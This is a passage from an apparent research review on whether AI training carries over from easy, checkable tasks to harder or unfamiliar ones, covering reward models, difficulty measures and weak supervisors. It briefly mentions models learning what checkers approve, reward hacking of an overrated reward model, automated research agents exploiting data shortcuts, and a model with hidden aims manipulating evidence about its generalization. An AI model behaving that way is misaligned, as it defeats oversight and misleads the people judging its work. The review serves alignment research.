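Each term in the formula is the model's accuracy on the hard questions. If the model gets 48 percent right with no examples, 56 percent with easy examples and 57 percent with hard examples, the SGR is 8/9, or 89 percent. The formula resembles PGR, but it uses the same model without examples, rather than a weaker supervisor, as its baseline.

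The questions came from four collections: ARC (school science for grades 3 to 8), high-school and college science and mathematics from MMLU, StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia that requires combining several facts) and GSM8K (school word problems). Six of the seven definitions of "hard" were based on one property each: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer or the number of reasoning steps. In GSM8K, for example, problems with two or three steps were easy and those with six or more were hard. Under the seventh definition, a question was hard if four small language models gave its correct answer a low probability.

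The researchers gave Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, only eight or ten examples in its prompt, or 160 examples when they adjusted its weights or trained a small classifier on its activations. With examples in the prompt, SGR was between 70 and 100 percent under all six human definitions of difficulty. Hase and colleagues think the model had already learned the relevant knowledge in pretraining and that a few correct examples, easy or hard, were enough to bring it out.

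People also label easy questions correctly more often than hard ones. When the researchers corrupted 10 percent of the easy labels and 20 percent of the hard ones, a model trained on the easy set did better on college questions than one trained on the hard set.

The range makes the figures look more precise than they are. Ten examples raised Llama 2's accuracy on the high-school and college questions combined only from 48.3 to 56.8 percent, and dividing by such a small gap makes SGR noisy. The estimate for college questions was 0.97, with a 95 percent margin of error of 0.59. The estimate for StrategyQA, which gave the lowest figure in the range, was 0.72 with a margin of 0.93, so it is compatible with no benefit. Only the ARC estimates by grade and by kind of thinking had margins of 0.2 or less.

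SGR was also lower when the examples were much easier than the test questions. On the college questions, it was 74 percent with eighth-grade science examples and 57 percent with third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that some test questions may have been in the pretraining data, and that their results may not hold for problems nobody can label, such as open scientific questions.

### Reward models trained on easy problems

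Training a model to judge solutions may carry over to harder problems better than training it to write them, because judging is often easier. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* using MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to 5. They gave the models solutions to the easy problems, levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

Sun and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the easy problems: solvers, which write solutions, and reward models, which score them, usually step by step. They then used the reward models to score solutions to hard problems as well. In one method, the solver wrote many solutions to a problem, and each solution counted as a vote for its answer, with a weight based on its score. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter solver got 52.5 percent of the 500 test problems right. Unweighted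 voting among 256 solutions gave at most 46.0 percent for solvers trained on the easy problems. The weights helped more on hard problems than on easy ones.

The reward model also supplied the scores for reinforcement learning. These are the results for solvers with 7 billion parameters, in percent correct:

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to easy problems | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
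| Solutions to problems of all levels | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |
| Easy solutions, then reinforcement learning on all questions | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

The last solver did better overall than an earlier system trained by reinforcement learning on all levels, which scored 33.0 percent. But little of the gain from its training came on hard problems. The percentages imply that 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the rise from 14.9 to 16.0 percent means three more correct answers, compared with 23 more on the easy problems. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, adding the hard questions to the training lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0 to 10.7 percent. Perhaps the solver learned to write solutions that the reward model overrated. Choosing among finished solutions limits this risk.

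Sun and colleagues also used true answers to hard problems indirectly, when they chose which version of each solver to keep by checking its accuracy on 500 further problems from all five levels. Burns and colleagues called a similar step cheating.

For each problem, a 34-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs, and a reward model trained only on introductory programming exercises chose the one it rated best. This raised the share of interview-level problems solved completely from 6.0 to 10.7 percent. On competition problems, the share rose from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100.

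### Difficulty estimated from models' answers

Hase and colleagues and Sun and colleagues mostly sorted questions into two or three groups by how hard people find them. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used ten groups, based on how hard models find the questions.

They used item response theory, a method that test designers developed to compare exam questions and students. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each question *i* a difficulty β<sub>i</sub> and each student *j* an ability θ<sub>j</sub>, and puts both on one scale. The chance that the student answers correctly is

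*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>j</sub> − β<sub>i</sub>)</sup>)

A student whose ability (θ) equals a question's difficulty (β) has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 88 percent if ability is two units higher and 12 percent if it is two units lower. Nobody observes θ or β directly, so a program estimates them by finding the values that best fit a large table of right and wrong answers. When every student answers every question, ranking questions by β is the same as ranking them by how many students got them wrong.

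Kordi and colleagues used language models as the students, collecting the answers of between 4,354 and 5,870 models to each of six data sets from a public leaderboard: ARC, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), the level 5 problems of MATH, BBH (a set of reasoning puzzles) and MuSR (questions about long stories such as murder mysteries). Estimating difficulty (β) from a random quarter of the models put the questions in almost exactly the same order. Newer models that were not used in the estimates also did worse on questions with higher β.

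Kordi and colleagues then divided each data set into ten equal bins, from bin 0 (easiest) to bin 9 (hardest). They trained a model on one bin, tested it on the other nine, and compared its accuracy before and after training. They repeated this for every bin and for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

The gains were largest in the bins next to the training bin and shrank with distance. After training on bin 0 of MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter model improved on neighbouring easy bins, but the benefit faded quickly from bin 5 upwards. At larger distances, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. Transfer from hard to easy was no more reliable. After training on the hardest bins of BBH, models did worse on its easy questions. Accuracy on ARC barely changed anywhere. On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer, but the Llama models showed little.

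Some of the weak results may come from small training sets. A bin contains about 1,200 questions in MMLU-Pro but only 117 in ARC and about 76 in MuSR. Kordi and colleagues left two other data sets out of their main results because models learned nothing clear from bins of fewer than 55 questions. ARC also leaves little room for improvement, since even Llama 2 answered 86 percent of its questions correctly without examples. The MMLU-Pro results are stronger evidence because its bins are larger and models have more room to improve on it.

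### Which difficulty decides what gets a label

Kordi and colleagues also compared their difficulty scores with the human measures that Hase and colleagues had used. The rank correlations were mostly close to zero. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the questions in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Questions with longer answers tended to be harder for models in MATH (0.56) but easier in MMLU-Pro (−0.28). The number of reasoning steps had a correlation with difficulty of 0.49 in GSM8K and −0.08 in MATH.

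One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving. This question was in the hardest bin, and two models with about 70 billion parameters got it wrong. A college question about classifying an enzyme that moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another was in the easiest bin.

The weak correlation is mostly good news for training on checkable tasks. People provide the labels, so the boundary between *S* and *T* follows human difficulty. If human difficulty is unrelated to model difficulty, people can label some questions in every model-difficulty bin. Suppose people label the 70 percent of questions that they find easiest. With no correlation, they would label 70 percent of the questions in the models' hardest bin. With a correlation of 0.56, they would label about 28 percent of them, if both kinds of difficulty are roughly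 normally distributed. Only a perfect correlation would leave that bin with no labels. Models trained on human-easy questions would then seldom have to make the long jumps between bins at which Kordi and colleagues saw transfer fail.

This reasoning may not extend beyond question collections. These contain only questions that somebody has answered, and each covers a narrow range of human difficulty. The MATH questions in this study, for instance, all come from the hardest of five levels. Narrowing the range of one measure usually weakens its correlation with another. Engineers find it harder to replace a payment database than to fix an invoice, and models probably do too. Also, school grades and answer lengths describe how hard a question is to answer, whereas the boundary of *S* depends on how hard the answer is to check.

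### Why the studies disagree

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated transfer because they used human measures of difficulty and coarse difficulty groups. Both criticisms have some merit. Many questions that people find easy are hard for models, so a model trained on a group chosen this way also trains on questions it finds hard. Hase and colleagues' comparison of third-grade and eighth-grade examples also shows transfer declining as the gap in difficulty grows. But they got high SGR with a model-based definition of difficulty too, so the definition of difficulty can't explain the whole disagreement.

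The studies also started with different kinds of models. Llama 2 was a base model, trained to predict text but not to answer questions. It solved only 4.8 percent of the GSM8K problems without examples and 56.2 percent with eight. Almost any correct example helps such a model. Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions, so the easy examples could bring out less additional ability.

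Suppose a model answers 50 percent of hard questions correctly after training on easy ones and 55 percent after training on hard ones. If it answered 20 percent correctly before training, its SGR is 30/35, or 86 percent. If it answered 52 percent correctly before training, the same trained scores give an SGR of −2/3, or −67 percent, because training on easy questions lowered its accuracy.

The amount of training differs too. Examples in a prompt leave a model's weights unchanged, while Kordi and colleagues updated all the weights in five passes through the bin. Such training can overwrite abilities the model already had, which may explain why some models got worse.

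The two sets of results are compatible. A few easy, correct labels can bring out much of what a model learned in pretraining, but more training on easy questions does not reliably make a capable model better at much harder ones. Developers today are usually in the second situation, because the models they want to use on tasks people cannot check have already been trained extensively on tasks people can check.

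### Puzzles that grow in size

Difficulty ratings combine many factors, but with puzzles, researchers can change one of them, size, while keeping the rules the same. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, used Sokoban, a game where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The training puzzles had a 6×6 grid and one box. The test puzzles had a 10×10 grid, a second box, or both, and a model had 30 steps to solve each one.

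The researchers compared ways of training. In one, the model trained only on the correct next move for each of 3,981 positions. In another, it trained on written-out reasoning that led to the move, with instructions that gave the four moves different names each time. In a third, it trained by reinforcement learning after brief training on written-out reasoning. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

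| Model and training | 6×6, one box | 10×10, one box | 6×6, two boxes | 10×10, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, moves only | 98 | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| Qwen, reasoning and varied instructions | 100 | 74 | 58 | 40 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 90 | 34 | 36 | 10 |
| Llama, moves only | 92 | 53 | 30 | 8 |
| Llama, reasoning and varied instructions | 99 | 67 | 58 | 30 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 43 | 18 | 5 | 2 |

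Written-out reasoning roughly doubled Qwen's success on the largest puzzles and almost quadrupled Llama's, but both models still failed on most of them despite almost perfect scores on the small ones. Results were similar in a card game where the models learned to combine four cards to make 24 and then had to do it with five. Qwen solved none of the five-card hands after training on answers alone, but solved 29 percent after training on reasoning with varied instructions. Llama solved 37 percent after reinforcement learning and 23 percent after training on reasoning.

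To make the reasoning examples, Lin and colleagues had another model write 16 solutions to each training problem, then used a checker to discard those with wrong answers. Training on reasoning therefore makes better use of checkable tasks but still requires them.

Part of the decline on larger puzzles may occur simply because they take more moves. A player who chooses each move correctly 99 percent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake solves a 10-move puzzle 90 percent of the time and a 30-move puzzle 74 percent of the time. Lin and colleagues do not separate this effect from worse choices on unfamiliar boards.

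The experiments also identified another cause of failure. When the instructions renamed the moves, for instance 1 for up and 2 for down, the Qwen model that was trained only on moves fell from 98 percent success to zero because it still wrote "up" and "down". When the researchers accepted the old words without telling the model, it solved 93 percent of the puzzles. "Follow the instructions" and "always use these four words" had fitted the training data equally well, and the model had learned the second rule. Using random names for the moves during training fixed the problem. Developers can use this remedy only for features that vary among tasks people can check, so it doesn't work for lengths beyond what people can check.

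The answers to hard tasks had some influence on the results, as in the work of Sun and colleagues. Lin and colleagues reported the version of each model with the best average score over the tests, including those on larger puzzles. A developer without those answers might therefore get lower scores.

### From verifiable rewards to open-ended tasks

A broader hope is that reinforcement learning on more and more verifiable tasks will eventually make models good at tasks with no verifier. Bowkis and colleagues trace this idea to a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and doubt it holds for tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed.

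The experiments in *Where and What to Reward?* test the part of the question that people can still check. Comparisons of mathematics training with chat training usually change both the questions and the source of the reward, but the researchers varied these separately. They trained the base model Qwen3-4B on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, general questions with known answers, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a program or small model that compared final answers with the known ones, or from a reward model trained on human preferences, which was not given the correct answers. The figures are percentages of correct answers for mathematics and code, and percentages of wins against a reference model for the two chat tests. Another language model judged the chat replies.

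| Training questions and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| General questions, answer checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

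Mathematics training with a checker closed 45 percent of the gap to the chat-trained model on AlpacaEval and 71 percent on Arena-Hard. More training with a checker didn't close the rest. An earlier model trained with an answer checker on 46 times as many general questions scored 30.3 and 65.0 on the two tests, about the same as the other checker-trained models. Replacing the checker with a reward model also made little difference as long as the questions were mathematical. On this evidence, a model has to practise open-ended requests, with a reward that depends on the quality of its answers, to become really good at them.

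Transfer in the other direction was almost complete. Chat training improved performance in mathematics about as much as mathematics training did, and mathematics training improved performance in code although its questions contained almost no programming. Training on a thousand chat requests produced most of the gain in mathematics and code. This suggests that much of the training brought out abilities the base model already had, as Hase and colleagues proposed for their easy examples.

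The size of the chat advantage depends on the judge. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge instead, chat training still led, but its lead over the checker-trained models on AlpacaEval shrank from 26–31 points to 10–13. The results cover only single replies, not long tasks, from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

People who can't check a task also can't build a trustworthy reward model for it, so the method that worked best here can't be used for such tasks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as less noisy than human preferences but limited to a narrow notion of quality, and recommends using both. Learned rewards also miss parts of quality. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports training a model with a reward designed to recognise expert writing. The model's score on that reward rose from 2.8 to 8.2, where human experts score 10, but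 its sentence lengths, paragraphs and use of semicolons became less like theirs. Adding simple programs that measured these features moved them back towards the human pattern without lowering the score. This was possible because someone had noticed the changes and could measure them.

Bowkis and colleagues list three assumptions a developer must make to rely on transfer from a checkable training task to the task that matters: good performance on one goes with good performance on the other, this link holds when the model moves from training to real use, and the performance itself holds too. They worry less about the last two, because developers can keep training the model on data from real use. Nobody can measure the first link directly without judging the results of the task that matters.

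### Using levels 1 and 2 to predict level 3

Carlsmith suggests estimating indirectly how well training carries over to tasks people cannot check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he includes a "behavioral science of generalization" among the methods that AI systems doing empirical research could test and improve. These methods could then help with conceptual research that is harder to evaluate. Suppose people can mark physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. Developers train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that a model trained on problems people can mark will also do well on level 3.

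The inference assumes that the step from level 2 to level 3 resembles the step from level 1 to level 2. The Sokoban results allow a small test of this, with the small puzzles as level 1, puzzles with either a larger grid or a second box as level 2, and puzzles with both as level 3. If each change multiplies the success rate by the same factor whether or not the other is present, the level 3 forecast for Qwen trained on reasoning with varied instructions is 0.74 × 0.58, or 43 percent. The actual rate was 40 percent. For Llama with the same training, the forecast is 39 percent and the actual rate was 30 percent. Across the ten combinations of model and training method that Lin and colleagues tested, the forecast is too high in eight, about right in one and too low in one, and the largest error is 11 percentage points. Forecasts from checkable levels were useful here but mostly optimistic, even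 though the rules of the game stayed the same.

A developer would also need to know how large the step to level 3 is. Kordi and colleagues' results suggest that the size of the step matters a great deal, but their measure of difficulty requires marking thousands of models' answers, and nobody can mark answers at level 3. People can still judge how hard a question seems, but within the question collections those judgments barely predicted which questions were hard for models.

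A further problem is that people can check both level 1 and level 2 tasks, so the test doesn't show whether training carries over to tasks they can't check. A model that has learned what checkers approve and one that has learned what is correct will both do very well on level 2, and will differ only at level 3.

Sandwiching would fix part of this. If first-year students supervised the training at level 1 and physicists marked the answers at level 2, which the students can't judge, a model that had only learned to convince students should do badly. The test still wouldn't detect mistakes that physicists share with their students.

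Carlsmith also notes that the method fails if a model manipulates the evidence about how it will generalize, which a model with hidden aims could do if it can tell level 2 from level 3 problems.

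## Experiments that move to unfamiliar domains

A company that has trained a model to judge code changes may also want it to judge hiring plans, for which the company has no labels. A hiring plan isn't necessarily harder to judge than a code change, but its quality depends on different things. Researchers imitate this situation by training on one kind of task and testing on another. In some experiments only the model faces unfamiliar tasks, while in others the supervisor also has to label tasks outside its field.

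### Sixty-nine shifts for reward models

Clymer and colleagues built 69 shifts in eight categories. Each shift pairs one data set for training with another for testing, and a reward model has to pick which of two replies follows an instruction better. Their reward models preferred replies that resembled internet text.

| Category | Example of training data | Example of test data |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Python programming | US history |
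| Quality | Poor replies and worse ones | Good replies and better ones |
| Difficulty | Easy mathematics | Hard mathematics |
| Similarity to pretraining text | Ordinary instructions | Puzzles that redefine words |
| Encoding | Instructions in English | Instructions in Spanish |
| Context | Mathematics questions | Writing mathematics exam questions |
| Unwanted personas | Ordinary instructions and exam questions | Questions that invite common human reasoning errors |
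| Spurious cues | Pairs in which the better reply is shorter | Pairs in which the better reply is longer |

The first six categories simply make the test data very different from the training data. Models often still performed well. A 30-billion-parameter reward model based on LLaMA, trained on Python problems, was right on 84 percent of US history questions. Clymer and colleagues divided each such accuracy by the accuracy the same model reaches when trained on a few hundred examples from the test domain. They call this ratio elicitation, and for history it was 87 percent.

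The last two categories test whether models have learned particular wrong lessons, and the models did much worse on them. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, the reward model preferred replies that repeated human misconceptions. It also preferred accurate answers even when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones. So it had not learned to check whether a reply follows the instruction. It also had not quite learned what a careful person would approve, because a careful person would reject the misconceptions.

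The trained reward model agreed with a simple baseline more often than it chose the correct reply. The baseline uses the original language model, without any training on labels, and picks whichever reply that model assigns a higher probability. The reward model agreed with it on 70 percent of the test examples and was right on only 66 percent. Clymer and colleagues checked whether the reward model had learned to choose the more probable reply as a shortcut during training, since that rule works fairly well on the training data. But the shortcut's accuracy on a training set barely predicted how often the reward model and the baseline made the same mistakes on the test set. They guess instead that models more easily learn to use features common in pretraining text, but they consider their evidence for this weak.

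Larger models did better on the first six categories but no better on the last two. Across all 69 shifts, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with a 13-billion model's and 0.74 with a 3-billion model's. A developer could therefore use a small model to find which shifts are likely to cause trouble in a somewhat larger one, although these models differed in size by at most a factor of ten.

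Clymer and colleagues then collected 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark called GENIES and tested seven training methods on it. They scored each method by its improvement over the baseline, as a share of the accuracy the model can reach with training on the test domain. A perfect method would have scored about 48 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 4 percent. The best method, Mass Mean Shift, scored 12 percent. It reads the model's judgement from a single direction in its activations, and on six of the 15 shifts it did about as well as guessing or worse. Accuracy on familiar data was a poor guide to these results, since fine-tuning was right 94 percent of the time when training and test data came from the same domain, compared with 86 percent for Mass Mean Shift.

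### Wrong labels and wrong domains

Those reward models learned from correct labels. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, combined the change of domain with weak supervision, which let them estimate how much each contributes to the loss. They took three data sets that record which of two replies is more helpful and three that record which is more harmless. A small model learned from the correct labels of one data set and labelled more examples from it, and a larger student trained on those labels. They then tested both models on the other two data sets in the same group, without further training.

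The results were erratic. A Llama student trained on the UltraFeedback data set beat its supervisor by 1.7 percentage points on UltraFeedback, 5.8 points on a second data set and 0.6 points on the third. On average, students trained on weak labels fell 1.0 point short of the best achievable accuracy in their own domain and 6.4 points short in the others. Students trained on correct labels from the original domain still fell 5.2 points short in the others, so weak labels accounted for only 1.2 of the 6.4 points.

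The proposed remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained student and adds a penalty whenever the student's internal representation of a reply moves away from the copy's. The penalty is meant to keep training on one narrow data set from overwriting general knowledge that is useful elsewhere. ANCHOR cut the loss from weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2, but the 5.2 points remained. In one case, a Qwen student trained with ANCHOR was still 2.6 points less accurate than its supervisor on an unfamiliar data set.

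Some of the 5.2 points may not reflect real mistakes. The data sets differ in their requests, in the style of the replies, and in who judged them and by what policy, and Le and colleagues can't separate these factors. If two groups of annotators disagree about what makes a reply helpful, no single model can match both, a problem described by the quantity λ in domain adaptation theory. Weak labels can also change their meaning between settings. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study in cell biology, calls this supervision drift. Its models learned something useful within one biological context, but one of them, tested on a different time point in the experiment, had an R² of −0.155, worse than always guessing the average.

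### A supervisor outside its own field

In Le and colleagues' experiments, the supervisor labelled only data of a kind it had trained on. People often have to judge work that is unfamiliar to them as well as difficult, as when a radiologist reads scans from a new type of machine. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) simulated this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They trained a weak supervisor on correct labels from one domain and had it label examples from a second domain. The student trained on those labels, and the researchers tested it on further examples from the second domain. The student therefore trains on the kind of input it will meet in use, but all its labels come from a supervisor that is unfamiliar with that domain.

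The first experiment used AlexNet, an old image classifier that Burns and colleagues also used, as the supervisor. AlexNet learned from ordinary photographs and then labelled photographs with 19 kinds of distortion, including blur, fog, snow and several kinds of noise. The student recovered 74 percent of the performance gap on undistorted photographs, but it did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 distortions.

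That count averages two versions of the experiment. With the standard AlexNet, the student was worse on six distortions. When the researchers retrained AlexNet's final layer, which they had to do to produce several different supervisors, the student was worse on 14. Most of the losses were small. The largest, for a distortion like looking through frosted glass, lowered accuracy from 9.6 to 7.8 percent. The student's failure to improve matters more than these losses. On photographs with Gaussian noise, the retrained supervisor was right about 4.7 percent of the time and its student 3.9 percent, while a student trained on correct labels reached 40 percent. With more than nine in ten labels wrong, the student had little to learn from. Lang and colleagues' theorem would not apply here either, since it requires most labels in each class to be right.

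### How RAVEN weights its supervisors

Supervisors that are equally good at home can differ a lot abroad. Jeon and colleagues trained sets of weak models that were identical except for their random starting values. On familiar data, their accuracies were within about two points of the average, but in new domains they varied much more. A student would do better to listen to the ones that cope, if it could tell which they are. Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, tries to work this out without any correct labels:

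1. Train several weak supervisors, usually three, on the original domain, and have each of them label the examples from the new domain.
2. Pick out the easy examples, on which all the supervisors give the same answer. Train the student on these alone for the first part of training. For images, the student keeps its pretrained network fixed and only learns a final layer.
3. Move on to all the examples. The label for each one is a weighted average of the supervisors' answers, and the weights start out equal.
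4. After each small batch of examples, adjust the student to fit the labels better, and adjust the weights to bring the labels closer to the student's answers. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

The main idea is in the fourth step, where training tries to minimize the sum of θ<sub>i</sub>*C*<sub>i</sub> over all supervisors. Here *C*<sub>i</sub> is the average mismatch between supervisor *i*'s answers and the student's, and θ<sub>i</sub> is that supervisor's weight. Suppose three supervisors have mismatches of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8. Equal weights give a total of 1.4, and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 1.2. Training therefore shifts weight towards the supervisor the student already agrees with most. At the very start, that choice would be arbitrary because the student's final layer is still untrained, so RAVEN begins with the easy examples and fixed weights.

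The student can find the best supervisor this way only if it agrees with that supervisor more than with the others. Jeon and colleagues explicitly assume this in their analysis by supposing that the combined answer of all the supervisors resembles the best supervisor's answer. The assumption held in most of their runs, where the most accurate supervisor usually ended up with the highest weight.

The assumption can fail even in a simple case. Suppose three reviewers judge replacements of a payment database. Two approve anything that passes its tests, and the third knows that the tests miss faults that appear under heavy load. On average the reviewers approve a replacement with such a fault, so the student learns to approve it too. The third reviewer then disagrees with the student most often, and RAVEN gives that reviewer less weight. RAVEN therefore needs several supervisors, at least one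 of whom is reliable, and the others must make different mistakes from one another. Jeon and colleagues say it is unclear whether models that differ only in their random starting values can represent the variety among human experts, although RAVEN also outperformed the other methods when the supervisors had different designs or training data.

The table gives results for six of their tests. The first five rows show the percentage of correct answers, and the last shows how often another model, GPT-4o, preferred the student's replies.

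| New domain | Weak supervisor | Student, one supervisor | Student, three with equal weights | Student, RAVEN with three | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 43.8 | 46.8 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue samples from a new hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images from a later period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
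| Product reviews by new customers (Llama) | 68.2 | 68.6 | 68.5 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| Medical exam from another country (7B student) | 25.7 | 26.0 | 25.7 | 26.5 | 27.6 |
| Harmless replies, after training supervisors on helpful ones | 59.8 | 61.4 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 67.0 |

RAVEN came first among the three weakly supervised students in every row. Jeon and colleagues report that, in relative terms, it recovered 55 percent more of the gap than the best rival methods for images, 57 percent more for text and 33 percent more for preferences. For images, the share recovered rose from about 10 to 16 percent, so about 84 percent of the gap remained. More than half of the improvement over a single supervisor came from using three and averaging them. For the product reviews, RAVEN recovered about three quarters of the gap, but the gap was only four points.

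RAVEN also helped on the distorted photographs. With the retrained supervisors, its students did worse than the supervisor on two distortions instead of 14. But on 11 others, it recovered less than 2 percent of the gap. Choosing well among supervisors helps when one of them can do the task, and none of them could on very noisy photographs.

### Misleading patterns in the supervisor's training

A supervisor may also have learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in its own domain but fails elsewhere. The standard example is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them and camels by the sand. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, worked out when a student can still outperform a supervisor that has learned such a correlation.

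The answer depends on the share of atypical examples, such as cows on sand, in three places. Write *a* for their share in the supervisor's training data, *b* for their share in the data that the supervisor labels for the student, and *t* for their share in the test. In a simplified model where the student has plenty of data and represents backgrounds quite differently from its supervisor, the expected errors are proportional to

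supervisor: *p* + *M*(*t* − *a*)²

student: 1 + *M*(*b* − *a*)²

Here *M* measures how far apart typical and atypical examples are in the supervisor's representation, and *p*, which is at least 2, grows with the number of features the supervisor uses to represent backgrounds.

With *p* = 3, *M* = 30, *a* = 0.4 and *t* = 0.5, the supervisor's error is 3.3. If the student's data have the same mix as the supervisor's (*b* = 0.4), the student's error is 1. If atypical examples make up only a tenth of the student's data (*b* = 0.1), the student's error is 3.7, so it would be better to use the supervisor directly. More data would not help, because the formula already assumes that the student has plenty.

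The formula implies that balancing the student's data, which ought to help, makes the student worse if the supervisor learned from unbalanced data, because it moves *b* away from *a*. Liu and colleagues found this on four collections of images, with supervisors and students drawn from five pretrained vision models. When the supervisor had learned from the original collections, in which at most 5 percent of examples were atypical, the student's average advantage was positive if its data had the same mix, and shrank as that data became more balanced. When the supervisor had been trained on balanced labels, balancing the student's data helped. A company could run into the same problem if it sends its model a wider variety of code changes while its reviewers know only the usual ones.

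Their remedy is to train the student once in the ordinary way, then train it again on the examples about which it is most confident. The second round uses an objective that penalises the student less for disagreeing with a label. The method needs no record of which examples are atypical. It improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons in which one of the two data sets was balanced and the other was not, and mean relative gains on the four collections ranged from 4 to 12 percent. It relies on the student's confidence being a good guide to which examples to use, which it may not be when that confidence rests on faulty reasons learned from the supervisor.

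### A training method that moved to new domains

The experiments so far tested whether a model's judgement carries over, while Anthropic's work on automated researchers tests whether a training method does. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model as well as possible using only a weak model's labels. The weak model was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong one was a Qwen base model with 4 billion. Each copy started from a different rough idea, ran its own experiments, and shared results with the others.

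The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of agent time, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they had in effect tuned their methods to the test data, which makes the results on other data more informative.

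Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to judging mathematics solutions and code, adjusting the settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still about twice the best human-tuned result on code. The second method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor on code. Wen and colleagues explain that the second method relies heavily on the strong model's own untrained judgements, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that a student can outdo its supervisor only after enough pretraining.

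Each domain had its own weak supervisor and its own training examples, so these figures don't show that judgement learned from chat carries over to code. A company that wanted to use the method on hiring plans would still need somebody to label hiring plans, even if badly. The agents also exploited shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data, and methods built on such shortcuts still scored well on the unfamiliar test problems.

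The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training infrastructure. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but according to the full write-up, it had scored 0.78 on the original task. Nobody knows how the method that scored 0.97 would have done.

The tested method corrects the supervisor's labels using the strong model's own judgments. It prompts the strong model to pick the better reply, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. It also estimates how often the weak supervisor is wrong on examples of that type, and combines this error rate with the strong model's judgment by Bayes' rule. Suppose the supervisor's label favors reply A and the supervisor is right 70 percent of the time on such examples. If the strong model gives A a 10 percent chance of being better, the combined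 estimate for A is 21 percent, and the label effectively flips. If the strong model gives A a 48 percent chance, the combined estimate is 68 percent, and the label hardly changes.

On the production data, most of the strong model's judgments were of the second sort, too close to 50/50 to correct anything. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for these judgments in a poor way, because they had the model choose between "A" and "B" in a single step, without reasoning first. They also suggest that, more generally, the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to develop them. Both explanations could be true, and one trial isn't enough to distinguish them.

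### How much domain matters

The evidence suggests that training transfers to some new domains more easily than others. A model trained to judge Python answers could judge history answers because pretraining had taught it a lot of history and both domains reward correct answers. Transfer was poor where the student knew less, as with code in the automated-researcher study, or where a misleading rule fitted the training domain as well as the right rule did. How different two subjects look to a person is a poor guide to whether either problem will occur.

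When people can score work in the new domain, a moderate amount of practice there improves performance considerably. In *Where and What to Reward?*, a model trained on half mathematics and half chat requests, with one reward model for both, won 54 percent of its comparisons on AlpacaEval. Training on mathematics alone gave 34 percent and training on chat alone gave 61 percent, so the 2,500 chat requests in the mix closed almost three quarters of the gap. The mixed model also did as well on mathematics as the model trained only on mathematics.

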